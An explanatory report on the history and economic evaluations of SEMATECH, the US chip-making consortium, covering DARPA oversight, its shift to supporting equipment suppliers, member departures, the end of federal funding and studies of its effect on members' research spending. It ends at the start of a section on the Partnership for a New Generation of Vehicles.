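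In April 1988 the Secretary of Defense made the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, responsible for overseeing SEMATECH. DARPA gave technical guidance and approved the operating plans, and its programme manager was a non-voting board member. The agency had most leverage before it provided any money. It considered the first plan too vague and persuaded SEMATECH to set clearer goals and milestones before the two signed an agreement in May 1988. SEMATECH also agreed that 20 per cent of the budget could go to outside projects involving members, equipment makers, universities and federal laboratories. DARPA did not write the programme itself, and a SEMATECH executive told GAO that the agency had neither micromanaged the consortium nor pushed it towards military research.

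Clark McFadden, a lawyer who chaired the session where Moore spoke, thought SEMATECH would probably not have formed without the government. Public involvement created a sense of urgency, he said, and made most companies feel they could not risk being left out.

Congress also wanted broader oversight of the consortium, so it created an Advisory Council of five officials and seven people from outside government. The council was supposed to advise on SEMATECH's goals and report on its progress every year. By November 1989 it had never met, because the Defense Department had not sent the President its nominees for the seven outside seats. A Commerce Department official wrote the council's first annual report anyway, recommending another $100 million.

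## SEMATECH's change of purpose and the members who left, 1989–1996

The executives who planned SEMATECH in 1987 intended to spend more than 80 per cent of its budget in-house, mostly to develop and demonstrate production methods in its own factory that members could then adopt, GAO reported in September 1992. According to the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH, the goal for 1993 was to produce chips with 0.35-micron lines at high yield and factory scale, six to twelve months ahead of the leading foreign companies. But from 1989, SEMATECH moved much of its money to the companies that built chip-making machines. Many members valued the new programme, though some had joined for the in-house production work.

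### The shared factory

SEMATECH's early planners had considered making DRAMs for sale. According to Reason's *DRAM Scam*, an attack on SEMATECH by a lawyer who represented foreign clients in trade matters, the American companies that still sold DRAMs did not want another competitor, and IBM feared it would have to buy the chips if nobody else did. The planners settled for research, and SEMATECH's charter barred it from producing chips for sale.

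This rule made it hard to learn about manufacturing. Chip makers generally believed that the cost of making a chip fell by about 30 per cent each time a company's total output doubled. At that rate, a chip that cost $10 at first would cost $3.43 once the company had made eight times as many. A factory that cannot sell its chips has little reason to make that many. T. J. Rodgers, the chief executive of Cypress Semiconductor and SEMATECH's most persistent critic, called learning without manufacturing "a preposterous charter".

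SEMATECH planned two production lines, one based on IBM's process for DRAMs and the other on AT&T's process for a faster kind of memory chip. Moore told the National Research Council symposium that the consortium made little progress at first despite spending heavily on these lines. It found that it could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume. SEMATECH reached its first goal, making chips with 0.8-micron features, in 1989. But it relied on borrowed technology, and American companies, including some non-members, had been selling chips with features that small since 1986.

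The members also had their own factories and secrets. The Los Angeles Times' *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* reported in October 1991 that large members such as IBM, AT&T, Motorola and Intel were spending far more on process development in-house than the consortium spent in Austin, and would not commit their best engineers to SEMATECH. Executives on SEMATECH's technical advisory board told GAO that the assignees were of high or very high quality, but these executives worked for the companies that had sent the assignees.

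In 1989 SEMATECH cut back its plans to make DRAMs but could not cancel all the equipment it had ordered. It bought a memory tester for $500,000 that May and sold it two years later for $105,000. When Bill George of Motorola became chief operating officer in March 1991, he considered closing the factory and kept a notebook page headed "Reasons we should have a fab" (a chip factory). He kept the factory open, but without the capacity for volume production. By 1992 SEMATECH was using only about 60 per cent of the factory's capacity. GAO thought that with better planning SEMATECH might have built a cheaper factory, designed to test individual machines and processes rather than run a whole production line.

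### The move to suppliers' machines

In early 1989 an internal study found that SEMATECH's members expected to buy less than 40 per cent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, and more than 60 per cent from Japanese ones. SEMATECH concluded that the American equipment industry would not survive the loss of business without a major effort. The consortium gave suppliers higher priority, spent less on manufacturing methods, and dropped its work on testing, assembling and packaging finished chips.

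The shift to vertical cooperation also let members reveal less to one another. Under SEMATECH's objectives for 1993 to 1997, the consortium would supply individual process steps and general methods, and the members would fit them into their proprietary production.

Estimates of how much of SEMATECH's spending shifted to equipment makers vary. Physics Today reported in 1990 that SEMATECH was spending nearly half its budget in Austin and giving the rest to equipment makers. GAO put outside research at about 48 per cent of the 1991 budget, while the Los Angeles Times put equipment programmes at more than 60 per cent in the same year, perhaps because it included work by SEMATECH's own staff on suppliers' machines. All three estimates are far above the 20 per cent that DARPA had secured for outside projects in 1988.

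By April 1992, SEMATECH had announced 13 contracts to improve machines already on the market and 30 joint development contracts for the next generation. In many cases the supplier paid part of the cost.

SEMATECH tested the machines in its members' factories, which had the high-volume production that its Austin site lacked. It bought machines, installed them on the production lines and collected data on how they performed. By the end of 1991 it had paid $31.3 million for equipment in members' plants. After a test, the member could buy the machine at its depreciated value or return it.

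SEMATECH also developed a common procedure for judging new machines. Engineers ran statistically designed experiments to find a machine's best settings, then did "marathon runs" to measure what it could do. A separate "cost of ownership" model combined a machine's purchase price, its running costs and its effect on the share of good chips. For example, a machine that costs $300,000 more than another but spoils 500 fewer wafers a year, each worth $1,000, makes up the difference in just over seven months. Texas Instruments told GAO that defective wafers often cost far more than buying and running the machine. At least eight members adopted the model, and more than 100 suppliers asked for the software. With common tests and specifications, suppliers had to do less custom work for each customer.

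In June 1990 the members approved guidelines called Partnering for Total Quality. They agreed to tell key suppliers about their plans, show them how the suppliers' machines performed over long periods in the factory, and support the suppliers' product development. When GAO interviewed executives from 26 suppliers, 23 said relations with SEMATECH's members had improved since the members adopted the guidelines. Some of these suppliers had SEMATECH contracts or hoped for them, so they had reason to answer positively.

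The members then began to plan further ahead. In 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association formed a committee to write a National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, and SEMATECH played a central part in drafting it, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. The roadmap gave chip makers, suppliers, universities and government laboratories a shared list of the technologies the industry would need, so they could plan their research around it.

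In 1992, SEMATECH adopted a new long-range plan, SEMATECH II. Flamm and Wang describe three aims: to shorten the time between new generations of technology, to use computer models in designing processes and machines, and to make the equipment and software within a factory work together better. The budget for 1993 to 1997 assigned $561 million of a planned $1 billion to outside research. SEMATECH also cut the number of its projects from about 60 in 1990 to 37 in 1992.

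### Three supplier projects

One of the more successful projects involved a Silicon Valley Group machine that processed the light-sensitive coating on wafers. Several chip makers had asked for their own modifications, and the company was trying to develop 28 subsystems at once. A SEMATECH team ranked the subsystems by importance, and the first ten became the standard machine. One member told GAO that this cut nine months from development. A single customer could not easily have done this, because it had no authority to rank its rivals' requests lower.

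SEMATECH's early work on computer-integrated manufacturing went badly. SEMATECH wanted machines and factory software from different suppliers to work together. In April 1990 it published a guide to the concepts, but three members told GAO they were dissatisfied with these first efforts. That October SEMATECH started a more practical project, helping suppliers make their products compatible and installing the results at two members' sites. One of the three dissatisfied members found this encouraging.

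SEMATECH's largest effort was in lithography, on which it spent $145 million between 1988 and 1992, mainly with two suppliers. One of them, GCA, made lithography machines called steppers. Japanese companies held more than 80 per cent of the world market for steppers by 1991. SEMATECH bought 14 of GCA's existing machines, tested them at four members' factories and used the results to help GCA design a new model. IBM bought the four steppers it had tested, while AMD leased two and returned two.

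In July 1992 GAO judged GCA's new steppers a technical success that had closed the gap with Japan, and Digital Equipment planned to use them in a new factory. But SEMATECH could only pay for development, not make chip makers buy the machines, and a few orders from its own members did not prove that GCA could win back enough of the market to survive.

### How the members' staff began to cooperate

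Moore recalled that before SEMATECH, fear of antitrust law had kept chip companies from talking openly about their work except at certain conferences. He and Spencer both remembered that once the companies could talk, they found they were working on the same problems. Several members told GAO they had been protecting similar trade secrets.

Each discovery of this kind would have made the next conversation easier, because an engineer who knows that a rival has the same secret loses little by discussing it. Moore said that the companies' internal research also became more efficient, with less duplication and fewer dead ends.

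GAO also interviewed 19 of the 79 assignees who returned to their companies between June 1990 and May 1991. Almost all said they would accept the assignment again. Fourteen rated the assignment valuable or very valuable, and 13 gave the same rating to its effect on their careers at their companies. The career result matters for recruitment because good engineers are less likely to volunteer if they expect to lose their place at their company. The interviews are weaker evidence of trust, since an engineer could enjoy two years in Austin without sharing much information.

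### The smaller companies' complaint

Rodgers argued that the large chip makers were using public money against their smaller American competitors. His first evidence came from a 1989 visit by Cypress engineers to Westech, a maker of wafer-polishing equipment. They noticed a machine in a back room that they were not allowed to see. Rodgers phoned Westech's president and got no clear answer.

He found the explanation a year later, when he was an expert witness in a dispute over SEMATECH's local taxes and could read its contracts. One contract barred Westech from supplying equipment developed under it to anyone but SEMATECH's members for one year after the equipment's normal introduction. Cypress's taxes were therefore helping to develop a machine that only its competitors could buy during that year.

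Rodgers also objected to what he called "kick-back contracts", under which SEMATECH paid money back to its members. When Intel tested an etching machine from Applied Materials, it got free use of the $1.5 million machine, $700,000 towards installation and $1.2 million for evaluating it. The total of $3.4 million was 23 per cent of Intel's yearly dues, according to Reason magazine. Such payments, like the reimbursements that some members had claimed, could have raised the government's real share above half.

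Suppliers without contracts also complained. Robert Graham, chief executive of the equipment maker Novellus, said SEMATECH acted as a kingmaker by choosing one company for each technology, usually the biggest. Other critics told the Los Angeles Times that members would have invested in the same equipment anyway, which would mean that the contracts led to little additional investment.

A SEMATECH spokesman defended the delay by saying that members were paying $100 million a year and "should get the first chance to buy and use" the results. On the payments, SEMATECH said that only 4 to 5 per cent of the $160 million it had awarded in equipment contracts had gone back to members, which comes to $6.4–8 million. Intel also did some work for its money, because evaluating an unproven machine takes engineers' time.

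In 1991 SEMATECH began letting suppliers sell new machines to anyone, including Japanese chip makers, as soon as the machines were ready. Members kept the right to order and receive them first. Rodgers made his complaint to Congress that July, but GAO says SEMATECH changed the rule because American suppliers could not succeed unless they competed worldwide.

The change did less to help small companies join. Most of the ten non-members that GAO interviewed, including Cypress, said they had stayed out mainly because they could not afford the minimum dues. They had gained little or nothing from SEMATECH's research, although five of the ten thought it was helping the industry as a whole at least moderately. SEMATECH kept the minimum and still charged new members back dues for every year since its founding, a rule meant to stop companies from waiting to see whether the consortium succeeded. The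 board agreed in principle to drop back dues after 1992, but had no serious applicant.

GAO suggested an associate membership that would give small companies access to part of the programme, while the president of the market research firm VLSI Research warned about free-riding by non-members.

### The departures of 1992

Three members withdrew in 1992, leaving 11. Flamm and Wang attribute the withdrawals to "a variety of reasons" and do not name the companies. By July, GAO was counting LSI Logic as a former member, and Micron had recently announced that it would leave. The third was probably Harris, which was still a member in September but had already told GAO that it was disappointed.

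Harris and LSI Logic both said they had not received the returns they expected, because they were more interested in SEMATECH's original strategy of raising yields and cutting costs through better manufacturing methods than in helping suppliers develop the next generation of machines. Micron did not answer GAO's questions. When it returned in 2007, it joined only a programme on reducing manufacturing costs, whose goals a spokesperson called "better aligned for our business needs" (Semiconductor Digest (2007)). This suggests a similar complaint, but a choice made 15 years later is weak evidence of why Micron left.

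The companies that left gave up their votes on the board, the right to send assignees, equal access to SEMATECH's technology and priority in buying new machines. Each saved at least $1 million a year in dues. The new sales rule had also reduced what a company lost by leaving, because former members could now buy the improved machines as soon as suppliers had enough to sell.

The larger members had more reason to stay. Six companies, including IBM, Motorola and AMD, told GAO they were at least breaking even on their contributions, and AT&T and Texas Instruments said they had first done so in 1991. The work on suppliers' machines kept most members in the consortium, but it better suited companies that expected to buy the next generation of equipment than those that wanted to run existing factories more cheaply.

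### Why the federal money ended

The government's five-year commitment ran out in fiscal 1992. DARPA proposed to give SEMATECH $80 million in 1993, then let companies and universities compete with it for the same annual sum. DARPA argued that because SEMATECH served the industry's needs, the industry should be mainly responsible for supporting it. SEMATECH worried that DARPA would favour research that was ten years from use over work that members could apply in two or three years.

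The members still wanted the subsidy then. Ten of the remaining 12 told GAO they would not pay more to make up for a cut in federal money. AT&T said the extra dues would have to come out of its own research. Congress continued to fund SEMATECH, but GAO pointed out that nobody had set criteria for deciding when to stop. It suggested possible tests, such as whether American chip makers had caught up with Japanese ones in equipment, costs and yields. Another option was to reduce the government's share each year.

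The argument for a subsidy soon weakened. American chip makers overtook Japanese ones in world market share in 1992, according to SEMATECH, so the emergency that had persuaded Congress to pay was over. The industry was also harder to treat as a contest between two countries. Texas Instruments and Hitachi had begun selling each other's memory products in 1989, according to *A Report to Congress* by the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH. Several other members later formed alliances with Japanese companies.

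In July 1994 SEMATECH's board voted to continue without federal money. That October the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1994) reported that the consortium would give up its $90 million a year from the Defense Department by late 1996. Congress made its last appropriation, $50 million, late in fiscal 1996. By then the members had paid $863 million in total, slightly more than the government had.

The decision was mutual in that DARPA had wanted to end the dedicated grant since 1992 and the members had stopped asking for it. Moore said the industry no longer thought it appropriate to request more public support, which surprised people in Washington, "where programs seem to have a life of their own".

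The members may also have wanted more of the benefits for themselves. In its final report to the Defense Department, SEMATECH said that as a private body it would have to emphasise competitive advantage for its members. The board wrote that aim into the mission statement in February 1996. Giving up the grant also freed SEMATECH from federal audits and grant rules.

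## What the evaluations of SEMATECH found, 1992–2003

By the time federal funding for SEMATECH ended, the government had spent $848 million on it and American chip makers had recovered. Many people in the industry gave the consortium some of the credit. But when Flamm and Wang looked in 2003 for rigorous studies of its effects, they found only three, which dealt with the members' returns on individual projects, their share prices and their research budgets.

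The study of research budgets caused the most argument, because economists disagreed about whether a fall in the members' spending counted against the subsidy.

### A model of rivals' research

The economists on both sides of this argument drew on models of how rivals choose their research budgets. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, described two firms that sell the same product. The firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research lowers a firm's production costs, and part of the benefit reaches its rival. In a slightly simplified form, the model is:

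price = a − Q

unit cost of firm i = A − xᵢ − βxⱼ

cost of firm i's research = γxᵢ²/2

Q is the two firms' total output, xᵢ is firm i's research and xⱼ is its rival's. A is the cost of making one unit before any research, and a is the price at which buyers would stop buying. β is again the share of a rival's research that benefits the firm. The last line means that a firm has to spend four times as much to get twice as much research.

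The firms can each choose the research that brings them the most profit, or they can choose together to maximise their combined profit. In both cases they still compete for customers. Solving the model gives:

research per firm, apart = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

research per firm, coordinated = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5γ − (1 + β)²]

With a − A = 10 and γ = 2, the results are:

| Spillover β | Research per firm, apart | Research per firm, coordinated | Total output, apart | Total output, coordinated |
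|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.63 | 1.59 | 8.77 | 7.94 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 8.89 | 8.89 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 | 8.77 | 10.42 |

In this model, coordination cuts research by about two-fifths when spillovers are small and raises it by almost four-fifths when they are large. When the spillover β is 0.5, a firm's gain from its rival's research equals its loss from the sales that research takes away. Buyers gain from coordination only when β is above 0.5, because the firms then produce more and the price falls.

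The level of research that is best for society is higher than what the firms choose in either case. It is 4.69 per firm at β = 0.2 and far higher at β = 0.8. A subsidy could therefore be worthwhile even for firms that already coordinate. But d'Aspremont and Jacquemin pointed out that coordination raises profits, so firms may have enough reason to coordinate without public money.

The model is hard to apply to SEMATECH because nobody measured the consortium's β, the share of a firm's research that spills over to other firms. In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggested that β depends on the kind of research, the product and the agreement between the firms. Generic, pre-competitive research tends to spill over more than work on a particular product.

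### Sharing and commitment

*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) sets out two hypotheses about what SEMATECH did for its members, "sharing" and "commitment".

The sharing hypothesis holds that SEMATECH removed duplicated work. Suppose three chip makers each spend $10 million testing the same new machine. If SEMATECH runs the tests once for all of them, the companies learn just as much and the total cost falls from $30 million to $10 million. Irwin and Klenow argued that this does not justify a subsidy, because the companies save money and should be willing to set up the joint project themselves.

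Under the commitment hypothesis, SEMATECH got its members to pay for research that each would otherwise have left to the others. Suppose none of the three companies will pay for the tests, because the supplier would use the results to improve machines that everyone can buy. If all three commit to paying dues, the tests go ahead and their total research spending rises. On this view, a subsidy is justified because outsiders also benefit, and it may be needed to keep members from leaving.

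The two hypotheses lead to different predictions about spending. If SEMATECH worked only through commitment, it could raise a member's research by no more than its dues, which were about 1 per cent of sales. The possible fall under sharing is larger, because each member gains access to research that 13 others and the government have helped to fund. Irwin and Klenow expressed this as:

effective research = own research + 2θ × all members' dues

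If 14 members of equal size each pay SEMATECH 1 per cent of their sales and the government matches their dues, SEMATECH's research budget equals 28 per cent of one member's sales. If a dollar of that research is worth θ dollars of a member's own research, each member can cut its own research by 28θ per cent of its sales and know as much as before. Including dues, its total spending falls by (28θ − 1) per cent of sales. If θ is 0.1, for example, the fall is 1.8 per cent of sales.

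Irwin and Klenow accepted that both effects could have occurred together. They also recognised that the formula depends on joint research substituting for in-house research. Flamm and Wang later made this one of their main objections.

### The estimated fall in members' research

Irwin and Klenow tested the predictions using Compustat, a database of listed companies' accounts. They found 71 American companies that had semiconductors as their main business and reported research spending, with data from 1970 to 1993. These included only six of SEMATECH's 14 founding members: AMD, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. IBM, AT&T and Hewlett-Packard were missing, presumably because chips were not their main business.

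On average, the six members spent 10.5 per cent of their sales on research before 1988 and 11.4 per cent afterwards. The average for non-members rose much more, from 7.4 to 11.3 per cent, but many of them were new companies that may have done more research from the start. Irwin and Klenow therefore used a regression that compared each company with its own past. It controlled for the company's age, its research the year before, and changes that affected the whole industry in a given year.

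Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership of SEMATECH lowered a company's research spending by between 1.0 and 1.8 per cent of its sales. Research spending here includes SEMATECH dues, so a member that paid 1 per cent of its sales in dues and cut its own research by the same amount would have shown no change. The members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991 and spent 10.6 per cent of that on research. Using a fall of 1.4 per cent of sales, Irwin and Klenow calculated that the members would have spent about $300 million more on research that year without SEMATECH.

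In their formula, a fall of 1.4 per cent gives a θ of about 0.09, which means that each dollar SEMATECH spent would have replaced about 9 cents of research at each member, or $1.20 across all 14. SEMATECH's research could therefore save the group money without being very useful to any one company.

Irwin and Klenow concluded that their results were more consistent with sharing than with commitment. They had also asked the 14 current and former members whether SEMATECH had changed their research spending. Only five answered, which is too few to support much of a conclusion. Three said it had made no difference to their total spending, and two said it had let them spend less.

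Critics of the subsidy cited an early version of the study, and Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing* used it to argue that SEMATECH subsidised research that companies would have done anyway. Irwin and Klenow themselves concluded less, calling the study "a small step" towards estimating SEMATECH's return to society. They could only compare members with non-members, so the comparison would be misleading if SEMATECH had changed what non-members spent. Companies had also chosen whether to join, and the attempt to correct for this had not worked well. Members' profits rose relative to other companies', as the sharing hypothesis predicts, but the productivity results were too erratic to be informative.

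### Flamm and Wang's reanalysis

Flamm and Wang obtained some of Irwin and Klenow's data and found that many of the 71 companies were poor comparisons for Intel or Texas Instruments. Only 11, including all six SEMATECH members, made a broad range of chips. Another 27 made more specialised chips, and ten were "fabless" companies, which design chips but do not make them. Eleven made only single components such as transistors, and the remaining 12 did not produce semiconductors directly.

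Flamm and Wang also found errors in Irwin and Klenow's published tables. Irwin and Klenow appeared to have swapped the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. Switching them back gives a fall in research spending of 1.0 to 1.5 per cent of sales, instead of 1.0 to 1.8. Flamm and Wang used the same data and a later version of the same software but could not reproduce most of the published standard errors, which measure how uncertain an estimate is.

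Another of Flamm and Wang's corrections is less convincing, because they may have read a fraction as a percentage. Irwin and Klenow estimated a fall of 1.04 per cent when they gave every company equal weight. Flamm and Wang say the figure should have been about 0.01 per cent, which would mean that the effect showed up only when large companies counted for more. But their corrected coefficient is 0.0104, exactly a hundredth of the original, and their rerun produced the same standard error.

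To get better estimates, they removed the unsuitable companies, added new ones and extended the data to 1998. The table gives the estimated change in members' research spending as a percentage of sales, with standard errors in brackets. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

| Companies in the comparison | Last year of data | Equal weight for each company | More weight for larger companies |
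|---|---|---|---|
| Broad-range chip makers | 1993 | −0.21 (0.89) | −1.29 (0.90) |
| Broad and specialised chip makers | 1993 | −0.68 (0.62) | −1.52 (0.59) |
| The same, with fabless companies | 1993 | +0.07 (0.66) | −1.21 (0.58) |
| Broad-range chip makers | 1998 | +1.24 (0.77) | −2.28 (1.13) |
| Broad and specialised chip makers | 1998 | −3.96 (3.04) | −2.25 (0.98) |
| The same, with fabless companies | 1998 | −6.53 (3.65) | −3.70 (1.24) |

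The additional data made the estimates less certain. When companies are weighted equally, the estimates range from a rise of about 1 per cent of sales to a fall of more than 6 per cent. Every estimate is negative when larger companies get more weight, and most are at least about twice their standard error. Flamm and Wang also tried a method based on year-to-year changes, because the original method can give biased results when there are few years of data. The standard errors were then so large that the fall was no longer statistically significant.

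The long-run estimates suggest that the model itself was flawed. Companies adjust their research budgets gradually, so the eventual effect of joining should be larger than the first year's. To calculate it, Flamm and Wang divided the first-year effect by one minus the share of last year's ratio of research spending to sales that carries over. For the first group of companies with data to 1998, this gives a fall in research spending equal to 8.7 per cent of sales. The members in Irwin and Klenow's sample spent about 11 per cent of their sales on research, so the estimate implies that they would have spent around 20 per cent without SEMATECH, which is hard to believe.

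Flamm and Wang then allowed the effect to vary over time, because SEMATECH had changed its programme so much. The largest fall came in 1998, after the subsidy had ended, when research rose sharply across the industry but less among members. They suggested that members' earlier joint work might have put them ahead and let them "hang back" while others caught up. However, one unusual year is weak evidence for this.

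By 1991 much of SEMATECH's money went to equipment and materials suppliers, so its effect on them matters too. Flamm and Wang compared suppliers that belonged to SEMI/SEMATECH with others that did not, and most of their estimates showed the members doing slightly more research. The estimates were again too uncertain to rule out that membership had no effect on research, or even reduced it.

Flamm and Wang thought that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending "somewhat", if the results could be believed at all. Branstetter and Sakakibara, by contrast, found that Japanese firms in more consortia spent more on research. Neither study of SEMATECH gives good reason to think that it raised its members' total spending, so it is not a very encouraging precedent for a government that wants rivals to spend more on research.

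### Why lower spending does not settle the subsidy question

Irwin and Klenow inferred from members' lower R&D spending that the firms were sharing research, and argued that this sharing was a reason not to subsidise the consortium. Flamm and Wang disputed both inferences.

Firms that commit to joint budgets can also spend less, as they do in the model when β = 0.2. In *Sematech* (1996), a companion article, Irwin and Klenow reported that most of what a company learned by producing chips stayed inside the company, although a significant part reached others. If research spilled over at a similar rate, β would have been below 0.5 and coordination alone could have lowered spending.

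A subsidy may be justified even without spillovers. Flamm and Wang cite a 1962 argument by the economist Kenneth Arrow that an inventor with a perfect patent usually cannot charge each customer the most they would pay. The invention may therefore be worth more to society than it earns, so companies may do too little research even if nobody can copy them. Companies can also do too much research, for example when several race for the same patent.

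Flamm and Wang's most important objection is to the assumption that joint research replaces in-house research, because joint research sometimes makes in-house research worthwhile. Suppose two chip makers each need $30 million of preliminary work before starting a $20 million project of their own that would bring in $45 million. Neither will go ahead alone, because it would spend $50 million to earn $45 million. If they share the preliminary work, each spends $15 million on it and $20 million on its own project, and makes a $10 million profit. Sharing therefore raises their combined research spending from nothing to $70 million.

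*The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models joint and in-house research that run in parallel and reinforce each other. Moore recalled that the members' internal research became more efficient, which suggests that the same happened at SEMATECH, at least to some extent. But Flamm and Wang knew of no evidence showing how much the consortium's projects had replaced the members' own work and how much they had added to it.

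Even if joint research simply replaced in-house work, the drop in spending might not have lasted. Companies that get the same knowledge for less money make higher profits, which attract new competitors that do their own research. Flamm and Wang argued that the industry's total effective research could then rise.

A fall in spending is therefore weak evidence about whether the public got good value. A better test would measure what chip makers, suppliers and their customers knew or could do because of SEMATECH, and what that was worth. The remaining evaluations came closer to measuring this, but with weaker methods.

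### Project returns, share prices and interviews

Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, studied projects that SEMATECH had finished by April 1993. They asked members what each project had been worth to them and calculated a rate of return. A company that pays $1 million for a project and gets back $1.3 million one year later, for example, has earned a 30 per cent return.

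The members had never kept systematic records of what they gained from SEMATECH, so many of the figures were guesses. When a company would not put a number on its benefits, Link, Teece and Finan counted them as zero, and noted that their results probably understated the true returns. The companies that did answer may have overestimated their benefits, since their managers had approved the dues. Link and Finan remarked in a companion paper, *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research* (1997), that such studies were rare because consortium managers and members expected them to be cumbersome and lacking in rigour.

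The study also covered only the members' own gains. When a government pays half the cost, members can profit from a project that loses money overall. If a project costs $2 million and is worth $1.5 million to its members, they earn a return of 50 per cent on the $1 million they pay, but the project loses money overall unless outsiders gain at least $500,000. The same problem would affect Intel's estimate, which Irwin and Klenow report, that it had saved $200–300 million through better yields and efficiency for dues of about $17 million a year.

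Nearly 20 years after SEMATECH's founding, one of its strategists made an even larger claim. He told a conference that members earned 540 per cent a year on their investment, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH's collaborative model*. He was promoting SEMATECH's way of working to other industries, so the figure should carry little weight.

In a 1996 doctoral dissertation, which Flamm and Wang summarise, John Horrigan used share prices instead of members' estimates. He examined how the stock market reacted when SEMATECH announced technical results. If investors think a new process will make a company more profitable, its shares should rise by more than the market's usual movements would explain.

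Horrigan found that share prices rose strongly for members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard. Shares in companies that mainly sold chips, such as Intel and AMD, hardly moved. One possible explanation is that better manufacturing makes chips cheaper, and competition passes most of the saving on to buyers. There was also some evidence that non-members' shares rose, which would fit with SEMATECH's results spilling over to them.

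If Horrigan was right, Irwin and Klenow's sample left out the members that gained the most. All six companies in the sample mainly sold chips, so their research budgets may not reflect how SEMATECH affected IBM or AT&T. But Horrigan measured only what investors expected when they heard SEMATECH's announcements, and those investors may have been wrong. SEMATECH also chose what to announce, so failures would have been less likely to appear.

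In a September 1992 review based mostly on interviews and SEMATECH's own records, GAO judged that the consortium had improved the American industry's technology while looking after the government's interest. GAO gave much of the credit to the members' senior executives, who set priorities and intervened when important projects fell behind. The consortium was on schedule to show by the end of that year that it could make advanced chips using only American equipment.

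The same review gives good reasons not to call the programme a complete success. SEMATECH's original mission was to restore American leadership in chip manufacturing by the end of 1992. GAO considered this unrealistic for five years' work on $200 million a year. American companies were about to catch up in equipment, but the market research firm VLSI Research expected Japanese producers to keep lower costs because more of their chips met specifications. The consortium had therefore made more progress on equipment than on how well companies used it, which had been the main worry in 1987.

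GAO could report what executives thought of SEMATECH, but it could not tell what would have happened without the consortium. GAO was uncertain whether other industries could repeat the result, or under what conditions. It also warned that better technology might not bring many more jobs to the United States, since members were building factories abroad and forming alliances with foreign companies. The National Academies wrote in 1992 that it was too early for a definitive assessment, because SEMATECH had completed only four years of its five-year plan.

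### Other explanations for the recovery

American chip makers overtook Japanese ones soon after SEMATECH began, and this is the best-known argument for the consortium. One member told Irwin and Klenow that SEMATECH was "a key ingredient in the resurgence". The timing makes it doubtful that SEMATECH fully explains the resurgence. The industry's profits began to recover in 1988, but SEMATECH did not open its factory until that November, so it could hardly have improved many companies' production by then.

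Irwin and Klenow thought that three other changes might account for most of the recovery. One was the fall in the dollar, which made American chips cheaper for foreign buyers and Japanese chips more expensive for American buyers. This would have helped members and non-members alike. Its effect on market share is harder to judge, because when the yen rises, the same Japanese sales are worth more in dollars.

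The 1986 trade agreement with Japan also helped the American companies that still made memory chips, including Micron and Texas Instruments, by raising the prices of those chips. Most American producers had already left that market, though. High prices also helped Japanese producers, so the agreement explains the recovery in American profits better than it explains Japan's loss of market share.

The third was the growing importance of microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. American companies, above all Intel, were strong in processors, while Japanese companies had concentrated on memory. As buyers spent more on processors, the American share of the chip market would have risen even if neither side's factories had improved. Little of this was due to SEMATECH, because its members designed their processors separately, though better equipment may still have helped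 Intel make them more cheaply.

Two further changes hurt Japanese companies directly. South Korean producers, led by Samsung, invested heavily in memory chips, the Japanese companies' strongest market, and took sales from them. The Japanese economy also slowed sharply after share and land prices collapsed at the start of the 1990s, which reduced demand at home and made it harder for companies to pay for new factories. These changes could have put American companies ahead of Japanese ones in market share even if American manufacturing had not improved.

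No study has separated these causes, and they may have reinforced one another. Still, the growth of processors and Korean competition in memory fit the change in market share well, and neither depended on SEMATECH. The case for the consortium is stronger in equipment, where it spent much of its money. Executives from member companies told GAO in 1991 that SEMATECH had led them to start buying more American machines. The consortium could plausibly have helped in this way, although the executives had helped choose the programme they were praising. GAO also found that two of SEMATECH's supplier projects were behind schedule.

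### The members who kept paying

Most members stayed in SEMATECH after the subsidy ended in 1996, and they contributed more than they had when the government was matching their dues. Flamm and Wang considered this the only certain evidence in the debate, reasoning that companies that pay the full price for research must believe it is worth having.

This is better evidence than what members told GAO in 1992. Most said then that they would not make up for a cut in federal money, but they had good reason to say so while Congress was deciding whether to continue the grant. Four years later, the industry was more prosperous and the members were willing to pay.

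However, the companies that stayed were the ones most likely to value the research, since the three that left had all questioned its new direction, according to Irwin and Klenow. The remaining members also chose to fund a different programme from the one Congress had agreed to support in 1987, so their decision provides little evidence about whether the early spending on the Austin factory was worthwhile.

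The dues were small compared with the members' research budgets. If a company sold $3 billion of chips and spent 10 per cent of that on research, the original maximum of $15 million was 5 per cent of its research budget. A large company might pay that much to keep in touch with suppliers and hear what its rivals were working on, even if it doubted that SEMATECH's research was worth the cost.

The members' continued payment shows only that SEMATECH was worth its cost to them. A subsidy is meant to pay for benefits that go to others, which companies would not count when deciding whether to renew. Their willingness to pay in 1996 could even suggest that the subsidy had gone on longer than necessary, but it does not show that they would have started the consortium without one. By 1996 they had almost a decade of experience sharing manufacturing research with one another, half of it at public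 expense, whereas in 1987 they had none.

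## The Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles, 1993–2002

On 29 September 1993, while SEMATECH still had its federal grant, President Clinton and the heads of Chrysler, Ford and General Motors announced a ten-year research programme on fuel-efficient cars. Like SEMATECH, the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles (PNGV) had a national mission, but it had no pooled dues or single budget. Committees of engineers and officials coordinated research that the carmakers, their suppliers and federal agencies paid for separately, and each company was to build its own car.

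### The bargain of 1993

The partners wanted to make American car manufacturing more competitive, to get useful innovations into ordinary cars quickly, and to develop a family car with up to three times the fuel economy of comparable 1994 models. Those models averaged 26.6 miles per gallon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles* (2003), so the target was about 80. The new car also had to match them in size, performance and cost, and meet safety and emission rules. The mileage target got most of the attention because it was easy to measure.

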